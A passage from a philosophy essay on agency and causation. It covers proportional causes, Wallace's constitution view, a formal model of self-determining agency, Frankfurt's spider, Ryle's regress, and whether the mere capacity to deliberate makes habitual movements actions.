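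One reply is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. Similarly, if the woman would have taken the bus whichever neurons had carried out her comparison, her preferring the bus is a better candidate than the exact pattern of neural firing.

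Himmelreich thinks proportionality can also be applied to agents. But the woman herself doesn't seem to be a very proportional cause of taking the bus, because the same woman would have walked if the forecast had been better. To explain why she took the bus, we need to mention something about her, such as her preference. She may still have caused it, but her preference is a more proportional cause.

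Wallace defends reduction but admits that most people would find it incredible. They think they cause their actions, and the standard theory seems to imply that things just happen in their minds. On his account, a reductive theory has to explain how events in the mind amount to the use of an ability, and then how using that ability amounts to a *person's* doing something. He thinks most theories explain only the first, and he traces people's disbelief to this gap.

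Wallace sets out the difficulty as a dilemma. If the woman's exercise of agency is just her mental states causing her movement, then either she is identical to those states or she contributes something extra. She isn't identical to them, and an extra contribution would contradict the theory. Choosing a special desire to represent her doesn't help, because it is then unclear whether she causes anything or the desire has replaced her.

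Wallace's solution is that one thing can depend entirely on others without being identical to them. A ballet isn't identical to its dancers' movements, but it isn't something separate that happens alongside them either. Squashing a clay statue destroys the statue but not the clay, even though the clay made up the whole statue. Wallace proposes that mental processes *constitute* a person's agency in a similar way, provided they are suitably connected with the rest of her psychology.

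He illustrates a failure of this connection with a man whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes him check the knob of a gas stove. The man adjusts his movements to avoid dropping a hot pan on his cat. But he will check the knob whether or not he approves of checking it, so he isn't fully in control of the checking.

On this view, incredulity shows that the standard theory is incomplete rather than false. A ballet might also seem to disappear if someone described it only as people moving their arms and legs, but it would reappear once we knew how the movements fit together. Wallace calls his proposal a sketch, and it leaves open exactly which arrangement of mental processes constitutes an agent. The deliberative account offers one candidate, an arrangement in which the person's movements depend on her comparison of predicted effects.

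### A separate law for the "I"

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi try to find a physical place for the agent by giving it a law of its own. Let x be the detailed physical state of a system, such as the activity of its neurons and the strength of their connections, and let X be its large-scale features. X *supervenes* on x, which means that X can't change unless x does, just as the temperature of a room can't change unless something about its molecules changes. We can write this as X = b(x). If the next physical state depends on both x and X, then

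xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, Xₜ) = p(xₜ, b(xₜ)).

The right-hand side depends only on x, so Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X has no causal power of its own.

To avoid this result, they add a list of symbols, c, that specifies an equation for the large-scale features to satisfy. In their example, the features are two neural networks, X and Y, and the equation is XY = YX, which means that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. The system measures how far it is from satisfying the equation and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Meanwhile c changes according to a separate law, P. Leaving out some variables for other influences, this gives

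xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, e(cₜ, xₜ)) and cₜ₊₁ = P(cₜ),

where e is the error. They say that P plays the role of the "I", because it changes the system's goals from within.

In these equations, x fails to determine the system's behaviour only because it leaves out c. A real system has to store the symbols somewhere, for example in memory cells. If we include those cells in the physical state, so that z = (x, c), the whole system follows a single law, zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ), and P describes just another physical mechanism.

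A heating system could also satisfy the equations. Suppose a timer switches the target from "bedroom as warm as the kitchen" to "bedroom as warm as the hall", and the heater reduces whatever difference remains. The timer is then P, but it isn't an "I". Ohmura and colleagues assume that P plays the role of the "I", and they acknowledge it is not yet clear how a system could determine *meaningful* goals for itself. Their formalism shows how a system can change its own goals by an internal rule, but it doesn't require the system to compare options or predict anything.

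### Spiders, commuters and tennis players

All these theories have to account for the many things people and animals do that seem to involve no deliberation. Frankfurt's example is a spider walking across a table. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the spider directly controls its legs and moves them for a purpose, unlike when a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them himself. Frankfurt thinks the same contrast separates a person's actions from the things that merely happen to her. If so, the contrast can't depend on anything that spiders lack.

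One response is that spiders may have intentions, a possibility Butterfill takes seriously in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, for instance, can look over a scene and then take a detour to their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. But Frankfurt needs only one creature that controls its movements without comparing options, and the behavior of *Portia* doesn't show that all spiders compare options.

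People also act with little deliberation. In *Agency and Alienation*, a woman puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper before catching the bus home. She hardly deliberates, but her agency isn't defective. A tennis player has about half a second to return a very fast serve. Her brain may well predict where the ball will go, but she doesn't have time to think through several shots. The rats that kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike show that a habit can operate without any prediction of its outcome.

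### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently always requires thinking first. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Suppose someone acts intelligently only if she first thinks intelligently about what to do.
2. Thinking about what to do is itself something that she does.
3. To do *that* intelligently, she would first have to think intelligently about how to think.
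4. This would go on for ever, so she could never act.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made a related argument about acting for reasons in 2012. Suppose the woman hears that the bus drivers may go on strike, and she starts thinking about how to get to campus. She has a reason to start, since the choice matters and she has time. She also has reasons to imagine the walk in the rain and to stop thinking once the answer is clear. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, she would have to deliberate about whether to do each of these things, then deliberate about that deliberation, and so on. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation helps people act for reasons but can't be what makes it possible.

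A defender of the deliberative account can reply that a comparison needn't be an action. When a chess program searches its moves, it doesn't use an earlier search to decide whether to search. Similarly, a mechanism in the woman's brain could compare options without her doing anything, and the regress would end with that mechanism.

But this reply makes the account depend on comparisons that people may know nothing about. When the woman starts thinking about the strike, some mechanism must already have compared thinking about it with doing something else. That could be true, but the experience of deliberating gives us no reason to believe it. The reply also doesn't help with habits, where there may be no comparison at all.

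### Is the capacity to deliberate enough?

The account could allow an action to rely on a comparison the person made earlier, as the woman with her card does. The commuter may have compared several ways home when she started her job and followed the best one ever since. But this explains only some habits. Someone may butter her toast to the edges because her father did, without ever having considered another way.

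An agent may instead need only the *capacity* to deliberate. The commuter has it, since she would look for another way home if the bus weren't running. But the capacity alone can't make a movement an action, because she also has it while sneezing. It has to be connected to the movement, as it is for the driver who lets the car roll. The commuter would stop reaching for her coat if she saw a wasp on it, but she couldn't stop a sneeze by predicting that it would wake the baby. So we could say that a movement is an action if the person's deliberating part would have changed the movement if it had predicted a bad enough result.

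This covers most habits and skills, and probably the tennis player too, since she chose to play and could decide to let the ball go past. But damage to the frontal lobes can leave people able to carry out familiar routines but much worse at planning. Suppose that overnight the commuter completely loses her capacity to compare options. The next day she puts on her coat, pays for her newspaper and steps around a puddle as before. If her agency depended on that capacity, she acted on the first day but not the second, which is strange because the same habits produced the same movements on both days.

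It is more plausible that she acts on both days. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argues that people do some things because they are aware of reasons for doing them and other things without any such awareness, and that the two kinds of action need different explanations. Being aware of a reason isn't the same as comparing options, but the deliberative account could divide actions in a similar way. It would then explain the woman's choice of the bus, and leave her walk around the puddle and the spider's walk across the table to another theory.
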